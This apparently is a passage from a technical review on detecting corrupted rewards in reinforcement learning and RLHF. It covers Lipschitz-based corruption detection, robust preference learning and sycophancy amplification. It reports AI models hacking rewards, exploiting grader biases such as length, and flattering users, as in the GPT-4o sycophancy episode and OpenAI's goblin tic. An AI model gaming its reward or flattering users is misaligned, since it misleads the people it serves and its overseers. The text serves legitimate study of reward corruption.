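Some evidence from language models supports this view. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model whose internal representation of an answer is meant to keep mainly what matters for human preference. In this representation, answers that GPT-4 flagged for common signs of reward hacking lay far from the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning, while its normal answers stayed close to them. Because GPT-4 was checking for known patterns, we can learn little from this result about hacks that resemble ordinary good answers.

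### Three assumptions and an algorithm

Mancuso and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. They drew on research into fair classification, where similar people should receive similar labels, and asked the same of rewards. In their notation, R(x) is the true reward of state x, C(x) is the reward the agent observes there, and d(x, y) is the distance between two states. A Spiky CRMDP is a Corrupt Reward MDP that satisfies three assumptions:

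1. At least one state is uncorrupted.
2. True rewards obey the Lipschitz condition, |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of states.
3. Every corrupt state violates this condition more, when compared with the uncorrupted states alone, than any uncorrupted state does when compared with all states.

The third assumption needs a way to measure violations, and the paper offers two. For a finite set A of states, they are

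NLV_A(x) = the number of states y in A with |C(x) − C(y)| > d(x, y)

TLV_A(x) = Σ over y in A of max(0, |C(x) − C(y)| − d(x, y)).

NLV is the number of violations, and TLV is the sum of their sizes. The paper's formula for TLV has "min" instead of "max", which must be a slip, because with "min" a real violation would add nothing and a pair that obeys the condition could add a negative amount.

The algorithm for finding corrupt states is short:

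1. Sort all states by their violations against the whole state space, largest first.
2. Take the next state on the list and measure its violations against every state not yet marked as corrupt.
3. If the result is above zero, mark the state as corrupt and return to step 2. If it is zero, stop.

Under the three assumptions, the algorithm marks every corrupt state and no others. By the third assumption, all the corrupt states are at the top of the list. When the algorithm reaches a corrupt state, every uncorrupted state is still unmarked. The corrupt state violates the condition with at least one of these uncorrupted states, so the algorithm marks it. When the algorithm reaches the first uncorrupted state, only uncorrupted states remain. Their observed rewards are true, so the second assumption rules out any violation among them, and the algorithm stops.

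The agent still needs some reward for the marked states. Mancuso and colleagues use the lowest value that the Lipschitz condition allows:

lb(x) = the maximum, over uncorrupted states y, of R(y) − d(x, y).

For an uncorrupted state this is its own reward. They prove that if at least one policy that is optimal for the true reward avoids all corrupt states, any policy that is optimal for lb is also optimal for the true reward. The lower bound never exceeds the true reward, and the corruption-avoiding policy earns the same total under both. Any policy that is optimal for lb must therefore earn at least that total in true reward.

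A matching upper bound, ub(x), is the minimum of R(y) + d(x, y). The gap between the bounds limits how much the agent can lose. The paper suggests that an agent with access to a costly supervisor could ask for the true reward of whichever state would lower this limit most, but does not test the idea.

Sorting the whole state space is impossible in environments much larger than toy ones, so the paper also gives an online version that checks one trajectory (the states visited in one episode) at a time. This version requires a stronger form of the third assumption, which must hold within every trajectory that any policy could produce. Mancuso and colleagues concede that this rules out many environments, but they expect many interesting ones to remain.

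### The Corners grid

The grid with the false corner, called *Corners* in the paper, has 25 cells. The table shows the observed rewards, with the true reward in brackets where it differs. The goal is at the top left and the agent starts at the bottom right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 (6) |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
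| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 11 (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The distance between two cells is the number of moves between them. With its false value of 11, the top right corner violates the condition with 8 uncorrupted cells, two in each of the top three rows and one in each of the other two rows. The bottom left corner also has 8 violations, by symmetry. The start cell has 2 violations, one with each corner, and no other uncorrupted cell has more than 1. Each false corner has a TLV of 17, and no uncorrupted cell has a TLV above 4.

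The algorithm therefore marks the two corners first. It then reaches the start cell, which has no violations left, and stops. The lower bound for each corner is 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be the true reward.

Mancuso and colleagues trained agents on this grid with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the corrupt reward and no protection, the agent went straight to a corner with a false reward and collected 73 points in observed reward and 48 in true reward. These totals fit an episode of eight moves, with three cells with correct rewards on the way and five visits to the corner. An agent that never left the start cell would also have earned 48 in true reward. With the online version of the algorithm, the agent earned the maximum true reward of 64.

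Protection slowed learning. The protected agent needed 57,000 episodes, 1.81 times the 31,410 needed by an ordinary agent that received the true reward. A second grid adds false rewards on the way to the goal, so every optimal path crosses one. The guarantee no longer applies there, but the agent still earned 64, after 2.08 times as many episodes. These episode counts are noisy, according to the paper.

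The online version has to count violations over distinct cells. An agent that walks up the right-hand edge and stays in the corner visits three honest cells once each and the corner five times. If the program counts every visit separately, each honest cell has five violations and the corner has only three, so the honest cells come first in the list and the algorithm marks them as corrupt.

### The same grid with a smooth fault

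Now suppose the fault reverses the whole grid from left to right. A tracking beacon mounted in the wrong corner of a room could cause this.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 (10) | 7 (9) | 8 | 9 (7) | 10 (6) |
| Row 2 | 6 (9) | 7 (9) | 8 | 9 (7) | 9 (6) |
| Row 3 | 6 (8) | 7 (8) | 8 | 8 (7) | 8 (6) |
| Row 4 | 6 (7) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 (6) |
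| Row 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Fourteen of the 25 rewards are false, yet no pair of cells violates the Lipschitz condition, because a mirror image of a smooth surface is equally smooth. The algorithm checks the first cell on its list, finds no violations and returns nothing. An agent that follows these rewards climbs the right-hand edge and collects an observed reward of 74, but its true reward is 48, the same as the unprotected agent's in the original experiment.

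This fault satisfies the first two assumptions and breaks only the third. It also shows the flaw in the argument that faults worth exploiting are easy to see. The false corner gives as much reward as the real goal, but the observed reward never changes by more than one point per move.

The Lipschitz condition does limit how large a hidden error can be. Let x be a corrupt state and y an uncorrupted one, and suppose the two show no violation. Then C(x) is at most R(y) + d(x, y), while R(x) is at least R(y) − d(x, y). Subtracting gives

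C(x) − R(x) ≤ 2 · d(x, y).

The top right corner is two moves from the nearest uncorrupted cell, so any hidden excess reward there can be at most 4 points, and in this grid it is exactly 4. The limit is useful near a state known to be uncorrupted. Further away it soon becomes too loose to be useful, and the algorithm cannot independently determine which states are uncorrupted.

The result is worse if the goal at the top left shows its true reward of 10 again while everything else stays reversed. This uncorrupted cell now has violations with five of its neighbours, each of which has only one violation. The algorithm marks the goal as corrupt and stops, and the lower bound replaces the goal's reward of 10 with 6. Nothing in the observed rewards reveals the mistake. Testing the third assumption would require knowing which states are corrupt, which is what the algorithm is supposed to find out.

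### Distances, and true rewards that jump

The designer also has to supply the distance, in the right units. Multiplying every distance in the *Corners* grid by five would allow the largest gap next to a false corner, 5 points over one move, and the algorithm would find no corruption. Halving the distances would make uncorrupted neighbours with rewards of 7 and 6 violate the condition. Mancuso and colleagues list learning the distance from data as a priority for future work.

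*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) describes a method that does not need a supplied distance. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a neural network to predict the probability of each interval from a state, an action and the next state. The agent then receives a reward corrected towards the most probable interval. In effect, this is the most common interval among similar situations, and the network learns from the data which situations are similar. The method came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

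In those 48 settings, the corruption moved up to 70% of the rewards into other intervals at random. Voting can still find the true interval at 70% if the errors are scattered. With six intervals and errors spread evenly over the five wrong ones, the true interval gets 30% of the votes and each wrong one gets 14%. Voting can't correct a corner that gives a false reward of 11 on every visit, because all the votes from that corner go to the same wrong interval.

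True rewards can also be sharp, and then the check fails even with a good distance measure. For example, changing "<" to "<=" in the condition of a loop over a list adds only one character, but the program may then read past the end of the list and fail its tests, so the score rightly drops from 1 to 0. One wrong sign can also invalidate a proof.

For the Lipschitz condition to hold, the distance between those two programs must be at least 1. If almost any small edit can flip the verdict, almost every pair of programs must be at least that far apart. But pass-or-fail scores never differ by more than 1, so hardly any pair could violate the condition, and the check would miss almost all corruption. With shorter distances, the check would flag uncorrupted verdicts. The isolated-and-sharp view therefore fits robots and sensors much better than it fits test suites.

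### A few wrong preference labels

Preference labels have no grid, but a similar assumption is available: most labels are right, and a few are badly wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, build it into the Bradley-Terry model by giving each comparison i its own correction δᵢ. If m is the lead that the reward model gives to the answer the rater chose, then

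P(rater chooses that answer in comparison i) = σ(mᵢ + δᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

With δᵢ = 0, this is the ordinary formula. A large positive δᵢ accounts for a label that contradicts the rewards, so the rewards themselves need not change to fit it. Their method, R³M, chooses the rewards and the corrections together to minimise

Σᵢ [ −log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ| ].

The penalty λ makes corrections costly, which keeps many of them at exactly zero. For given rewards and λ below 1, the best correction is

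δᵢ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ).

In ordinary fitting, a label pushes the reward model to raise m with strength 1 − σ(m), which approaches 1 when the model's scores strongly contradict the label. R³M caps this strength at λ.

An obviously wrong label still has some influence when its pull is capped. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wanted that influence to shrink to zero. They worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They proved that none of five existing DPO losses has this property. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the pull by σ(m) raised to a power γ, which they usually set to 2. The table below shows the pulls calculated from these formulas, with the last column correct up to a constant factor.

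| Lead of the chosen answer, m | Ordinary fitting | R³M, λ = 0.3 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.30 | below 0.00001 |

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on R³M's squared error in estimating reward gaps, averaged over the comparisons. The error is at most a constant times (s + K)/n, where n is the number of labels, s is the number of corrupt labels, and K is the number of possible prompt-answer pairs. If s is no larger than K, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data. But it shrinks towards zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. If raters always get 10% of labels wrong, s/n stays at 0.1 however many labels the developer buys.

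The theorem also supports R³M less than it seems to. It sets the penalty to a value equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, where every correction is zero and R³M reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting. The theorem therefore bounds the damage that a few outliers can do to ordinary fitting, but it doesn't show that the corrections reduce that damage, which only the experiments support.

In those experiments, R³M beat ordinary fitting in all but one of the settings with three simulated robots, although the results varied a lot between runs. Bukharin and colleagues also tested a DPO version on Llama-2 7B, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. On dialogue, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for plain DPO. On summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, gaps of about four points are encouraging but could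 partly be luck. Training once, dropping the most doubtful labels and training again did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but took twice as much training.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, come closer to the grid algorithm. They measure the distance between answers using a frozen language model's embeddings, and they assume that the reward model is Lipschitz in that space. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches rated answers with the reward model's predictions and leaves out those whose ratings fit worst with predictions for similar answers. After the team flipped labels in three datasets, SelectiveRM had a lower mean squared error than every other method tested. On a safety dataset, for example, its error was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training. It works best when the share it leaves out is close to the true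 share of wrong labels, which a developer would rarely know.

The idea that only a few labels are wrong is still an assumption, because estimates of the share vary widely even on one dataset. For Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, R³M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of labels, Fujisawa and colleagues estimated about 25% contamination, and Pan and colleagues flagged 39% with Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable label errors. Pan and colleagues' figures for other datasets range from 1.4% to 48%. These methods don't measure exactly the same thing. The R³M figure depends on λ, and at λ = 0.3 even a label that the reward model supports by half a point receives a positive correction. Hölder-DPO's estimates can also be too low. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film-review continuations, it estimated 24% with the default γ.

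### Errors that share a direction

As with pass-or-fail scores, a high error rate can be harmless if the errors are independent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend it had found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, most such flips fall on pairs with similar rewards, where a mistake does little harm.

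If the flip rate ε is known, training can even correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for DPO, where L(w, l) is the ordinary loss with w as the winner and l as the loser:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. The correction breaks down at ε = 0.5. Small datasets reach their limits at lower error rates. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a study of learning from preferences between trajectories, cites evidence that Bradley-Terry reward learning degrades above a 10% error rate. Every method it tested degraded at 40%.

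None of this helps when errors all favor the same kind of answer. Suppose raters compare long, wrong answers with short, correct ones and choose the long answer 60% of the time. Ordinary fitting scores the long answers 0.41 points higher (ln(0.6/0.4)), while R³M with λ = 0.3 scores them 1.39 points higher. At that gap, each label for a long answer has a pull of 0.2 and each label for a short one has the capped pull of 0.3, so the two sides balance (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3). R³M applies a positive correction only to the correct labels, treating them as outliers because they are the minority, and makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

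The false labels could still be a small share of the whole dataset. If only one comparison in twenty is between a long, wrong answer and a short, correct one, the false labels make up 3% of the total. This would be consistent with the theorem, because it limits only the average error over all comparisons, and the error on a rare kind can be much larger than the average.

One of the robot experiments comes close to this case. Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in reward, so all the errors were on the pairs where the correct label was clearest. They flipped 6.25% of the pairs in the mildest setting, and the same rule gives 25% in the harshest. In the harshest setting, ordinary fitting reached 8% to 21% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, depending on the robot, and R³M reached 16% to 26%. R³M was still better, but neither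 result would be usable.

More data doesn't solve the problem either. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for simulated robot tasks on between 200 and 2,000 comparisons. The standard methods improved slightly and then plateaued. The paper attributes the plateau to their reliance on features that merely accompany good behaviour, and extra comparisons reinforced that reliance.

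Human labels probably contain errors that follow a pattern. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) links inconsistent labels to the framing of the prompt and the type of content, and argues that pooling more raters may not remove them. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the dialogue labels Hölder-DPO rejected came from harmful requests that a model should refuse, where both answers supplied information and raters ranked them inconsistently. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when wrong labels show the same regular patterns as correct ones. A shared preference among raters for long or flattering answers would produce such labels, and neighbouring labels would then agree with the error instead of exposing it.

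## The view that corruption is mostly gradual

People who expect most corruption to be gradual start from biases that raters share, such as a taste for long or flattering answers. Even if such a bias stays small and constant, training can make its effect grow. Slow growth is likely when training keeps selecting for the same small bias, when the model moves away from the answers its grader learned from, when the model's outputs are reused as training data, or when many small sources of corruption change on different days. Someone who corrupts scores deliberately may also prefer slow change because it attracts less attention.

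### A small bias selected again and again

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a developer trains a chatbot against a fixed reward. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training found the best possible compromise between the two, the new probability of answer y to prompt x would be

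π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose agreement adds b to an answer's reward, and agreeing and correcting answers are otherwise alike in reward. Adding up the formula over each group gives

odds of agreement after training = odds before · exp(βb).

If a developer trains in rounds, each starting from the previous model, every round multiplies the odds by the same factor. With a factor of 1.1 and a starting share of 1%, agreement spreads like this:

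| Round | 0 | 10 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreeing answers | 1% | 2.6% | 9% | 49% | 91% | 99% |

As with the false corner in the grid, the average corruption rises even though the grader's bias is b in every round. It goes from 0.01b to 0.99b. The early trend is a poor guide to the later one. A straight line through rounds 0 and 24 predicts 17% at round 48.

The growth need not be this regular. Shapira and colleagues show that, under strong optimisation, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the average of exp(βr) in each group, which a few very high rewards can dominate. For example, suppose every correcting answer earns a reward of 0.5, while 98% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 2% earn 5. Agreeing answers then earn less on average (0.1). If the starting model agrees half the time, its agreement rate falls to 48% at β = 0.25 but rises to 71% at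 β = 1 and 95% at β = 1.5. A team that tested only weak optimisation would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a misspecified reward may produce a discontinuous jump in behaviour. The formula above allows both gradual and sudden changes. For example, the starting model might give answers A and B equally often, while A's reward drifts from 0.01 below B's to 0.01 above it. At β = 1, A's share rises from 49.75% to 50.25%. At β = 1,000, it rises from almost 0 to almost 100%. Stronger optimisation therefore makes a slow drift in the reward look more like a sudden change in the model. The paper's example is an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to exploit evaluators' biases through RLHF. That experiment compared models only before and after training, so it provides little evidence of how quickly they changed.

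To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic answers, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several ordinary answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that selecting for reward shifts sycophancy in the direction the reward favours, but weaker evidence that sycophancy rises gradually during training, since the experiment varied the amount of selection and did not follow a model through training.

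### A fixed grader and a moving model

A reward model can also become less accurate without changing. Developers typically fit it to pairs of answers from the starting model, and training then moves the chatbot towards answers that were rare or absent in those pairs. A statistical review from 2026, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares this to a feedback loop, because the developer estimates the objective from data and then changes the data by optimising that objective.

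Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the argument in terms of two reward models with the same architecture. Let θ° be the one that best fits human preferences on the starting model's answers, and θ* the one that best fits them on the answers the chatbot gives now. By definition,

loss of θ° on current answers ≥ loss of θ* on current answers.

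The two sides are equal while the chatbot still answers like the starting model, which is typically true only for the first update. Buying more labels on old answers doesn't close the gap, because even unlimited labels of this kind lead to θ°. The argument depends on the architecture being too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Otherwise, a single reward model could be best on both sets of answers.

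In a toy problem with a very small network as the reward model, the true reward first improved and then worsened as the agent moved away from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues then tried a remedy on language models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. They periodically refitted the small reward model to the original labels, giving more weight to answers the current chatbot was likely to write. With Pythia 1B, a small language model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

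Staleness in the grader may explain only part of that gain. The method also changes the penalty to measure distance from the latest chatbot instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without correcting the grader. The correction was mild because the team raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep the estimates stable. A pair of answers that had become a million times more likely would count at most 1.4% more.

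Some frozen graders show little or no decline during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze it and used it to train the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the gap didn't widen. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked a frozen grader for 310 steps and found no significant trend in how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

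That second result covers only the runs the paper calls healthy. When the same grader supplied a continuous score, every run declined later in training and the answers became steadily longer or shorter, as the model exploited what remained of a length bias. Converting the score to a yes or no kept training stable but gave up some of the best results, plausibly because a few extra words can always raise a continuous score slightly but rarely turn a no into a yes. A model that changes during training therefore produces gradual corruption only if the grader has an error that the model can exploit in small steps. Both studies were also short, so they could have missed a slower trend.

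### Outputs that return as training data

Developers often train a new model partly on answers written by an older one, which lets a habit survive from one generation to the next. A simple model shows when it will grow. Let p be the rate of the habit in one generation, f the share of the next generation's training examples that come from it, and p₀ the rate in all other examples. If a biased reward then multiplies the habit by g, the next generation's rate is

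p′ = g · (f · p + (1 − f) · p₀).

While the habit is rare, it keeps growing if g · f is above 1 and levels off if g · f is below 1. Suppose the habit appears once per 1,000 answers in other text, and the reward multiplies its rate by 1.5 (g). If half the training examples come from the previous model (f = 0.5), the rate approaches 3 per 1,000 and stays there. If 80% do (f = 0.8), the rate rises to 1.5, 2.1, 2.8, 3.7 and then 4.7 per 1,000 over five generations. Removing the biased reward then would lower the rate only to 4.0 in the sixth generation, because the old answers would still be in the training data.

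### A hundred sudden changes that look like one slow one

Sudden changes in individual raters can also produce a gradual rise in their average score, without any feedback from the model. Suppose 100 raters score answers every day, and each becomes more lenient by 0.2 overnight, on a random day within a 50-day period. On an average day, two raters change, and each raises the group's average by 0.2/100, or 0.002. The average therefore climbs by about 0.004 a day and ends 0.2 higher.

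Splitting the stream by rater separates the ramp into 100 steps, each with a date that an engineer can check for a cause. The split has to match the actual sources of the corruption. If every rater handles every topic, splitting by topic produces the same ramp in each topic.

Splitting the data by rater also slows detection. Suppose there are 100 raters and the noise in each rater's daily average has a standard deviation of 0.2, which falls to 0.02 for the group's average. With a fixed baseline, a 1% chance of a false alarm and the ideal bets from the earlier delay calculation, the group's average triggers an alarm after about 9 days. Monitoring the raters separately at the same overall risk limits each to a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a single rater's jump then takes about 18 days to detect. It makes sense to use the group's average for the alarm and the individual streams for diagnosis.

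In machine learning, a smooth overall curve can also hide separate drops. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained small networks on a task made up of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The error on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, while the overall error fell smoothly. In real language models, however, most of the individual predictions they examined improved at several model sizes, so splitting a smooth curve into its parts does not always reveal clean steps.

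According to the review *Slow or sudden*, averaging across animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert, and researchers noted problems with averaging as early as the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist Estes's warning that an average curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves. A smooth rise in graders' average score is therefore weak evidence that any one of them changed slowly.

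### Which drift reaches the model

Some drift has no effect on training, however large it becomes. A Bradley-Terry probability depends only on rᵢ − rⱼ. If both rewards rise by c, then

(rᵢ + c) − (rⱼ + c) = rᵢ − rⱼ,

and the probability is unchanged. Raters who become more generous to all answers therefore leave no trace in their comparisons.

Group-normalised training, such as GRPO, gives each answer the advantage

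Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Adding c to every reward raises r̄ by c and leaves s alone, so

A′ᵢ = (rᵢ + c − r̄ − c) / s = Aᵢ.

The offset cancels only if it is the same for all the answers being compared, so the cancellation fails if the judge changes after scoring half of a group. It also fails at the top of a bounded scale. If a judge adds 0.05 but cannot go above 1, answers at 0.96 and 0.99 both end up at 1. An offset also matters wherever a developer uses the score itself, for example to keep every answer above 0.8 as future training data.

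A drift in the weight of a feature does not cancel. Write the reward as rᵢ = qᵢ + w · fᵢ, where q is the answer's quality, f is a feature such as length, and w is the weight the grader gives to that feature. Then

rᵢ − rⱼ = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + w · (fᵢ − fⱼ)

Aᵢ = [(qᵢ − q̄) + w · (fᵢ − f̄)] / s.

In both formulas, w disappears only if the answers have the same value of f.

Suppose a reward equals an answer's quality plus w for every hundred words. A 100-word answer with a quality of 1 then outscores a padded 400-word answer with a quality of 0.8 by 0.2 − 3w. If w starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 a month, the short answer's chance of winning a comparison falls from 55% to 46% over a year. In a GRPO group containing only these two answers, the higher-scoring one always has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so the drift has no effect on the update for six months and reverses it in the seventh. Real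 training uses larger groups and many prompts, with reversals at different times, so the overall push on the model would usually change gradually.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the corresponding result for pass-or-fail graders. The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is J/σ, where J is the pass rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of all the verdicts. If J falls below 0, training favours wrong answers. The table covers two kinds of leniency for a model that gets half its answers right.

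| Grader | Pass rate, correct answers | Pass rate, wrong answers | Overall pass rate | Advantage of correct over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.20 |
| More lenient to all answers | 95% | 35% | 65% | 1.26 |
| More lenient to wrong answers only | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.82 |

The harmless change raises the overall pass rate by 15 points and the harmful one raises it by 10, so a team that monitors only the average score would get a stronger warning from the harmless change. Comparing the scores of similar answers with and without a suspicious feature is more informative, and OpenAI found the cause of its goblins this way.

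### Goblins across several releases

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them for a few months.

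The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4. An OpenAI chart compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 for each of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The concentration in Nerdy gave OpenAI its first real clue.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task from reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out because it favoured the answers with those words in most of the datasets. In its effect on the model, this is a drift in the weight of a feature. Neither cancellation applies, because the answers compete on the same task and only some of them contain the words.

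The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI found that mentions of them rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, and the model learns to write more of them. Developers then reuse the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

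The evidence for the loop is good but incomplete. Near-equal growth during training is hard to reconcile with the chart, in which Nerdy rose about 60 times as much as the default. The training and production figures measure different things, which may account for the gap, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. Finding the words in the fine-tuning data shows that the loop could operate, but not how much of the growth it caused.

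OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. Codex needed a stopgap instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, to avoid mentioning goblins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

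Whether this was gradual depends on which part of the process one looks at. The bias in the reward may have been constant, while the habit grew during training and again across model generations. Users saw it change in steps, because the model they talk to changes when OpenAI releases a new one. GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins also fell in a step in mid-March, because a personality was withdrawn. Any of the standard methods would easily detect a 175% rise in a word count over ChatGPT's traffic, but nobody was tracking this word until a researcher asked. Slow growth helped the problem persist, but what was measured probably mattered more than which detector was used.

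### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophancy episode a year earlier was much faster. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

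OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was handled, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

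Changes that are harmless one at a time can easily do harm together. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Testing each change separately would miss this, because the honest answer would still score higher in every test.

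User ratings may be especially prone to this. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistakes. Users who give thumbs ratings are judging answers to their own prompts, but the conjecture is untested.

The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. In small-scale A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

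The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had taught the model to seek. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. More users would not have fixed this, and even a detector with no false alarms would have shown an improvement.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update gives little support to the view that corruption is mostly gradual. Users saw a sudden change over a two-day rollout, and the known cause was a deliberate change to the mix of rewards. Sycophancy may have been rising slowly before then. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If several of those updates each made the model slightly more agreeable, sycophancy would have risen gradually before the large final increase. OpenAI's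 accounts give no sycophancy scores for the earlier versions, so checking this would require testing all the versions on the same prompts.

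## The view that only a fixed outside reference can tell

Change detectors and the Lipschitz check both use only scores from the suspect grader. On a third view, those scores can never be enough, and the team also needs some judgements that the current grader did not make.

### One pass rate, two explanations

Take a grader that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a model that gets half its answers right. The overall pass rate is 50%. A month later it is 60%. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then

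pass rate = a · P(pass | correct) + (1 − a) · P(pass | wrong).

The model may have improved and now get two thirds of its answers right, which gives 0.67 · 0.8 + 0.33 · 0.2 = 0.6. Or it may still get half right, while the grader now passes 40% of wrong answers, which gives 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6.

If the verdicts are independent, each sequence of passes and fails is as probable under one explanation as under the other, so no statistic computed from the sequence can distinguish them. More data would make the team more certain that the pass rate had risen, but wouldn't help them determine why.

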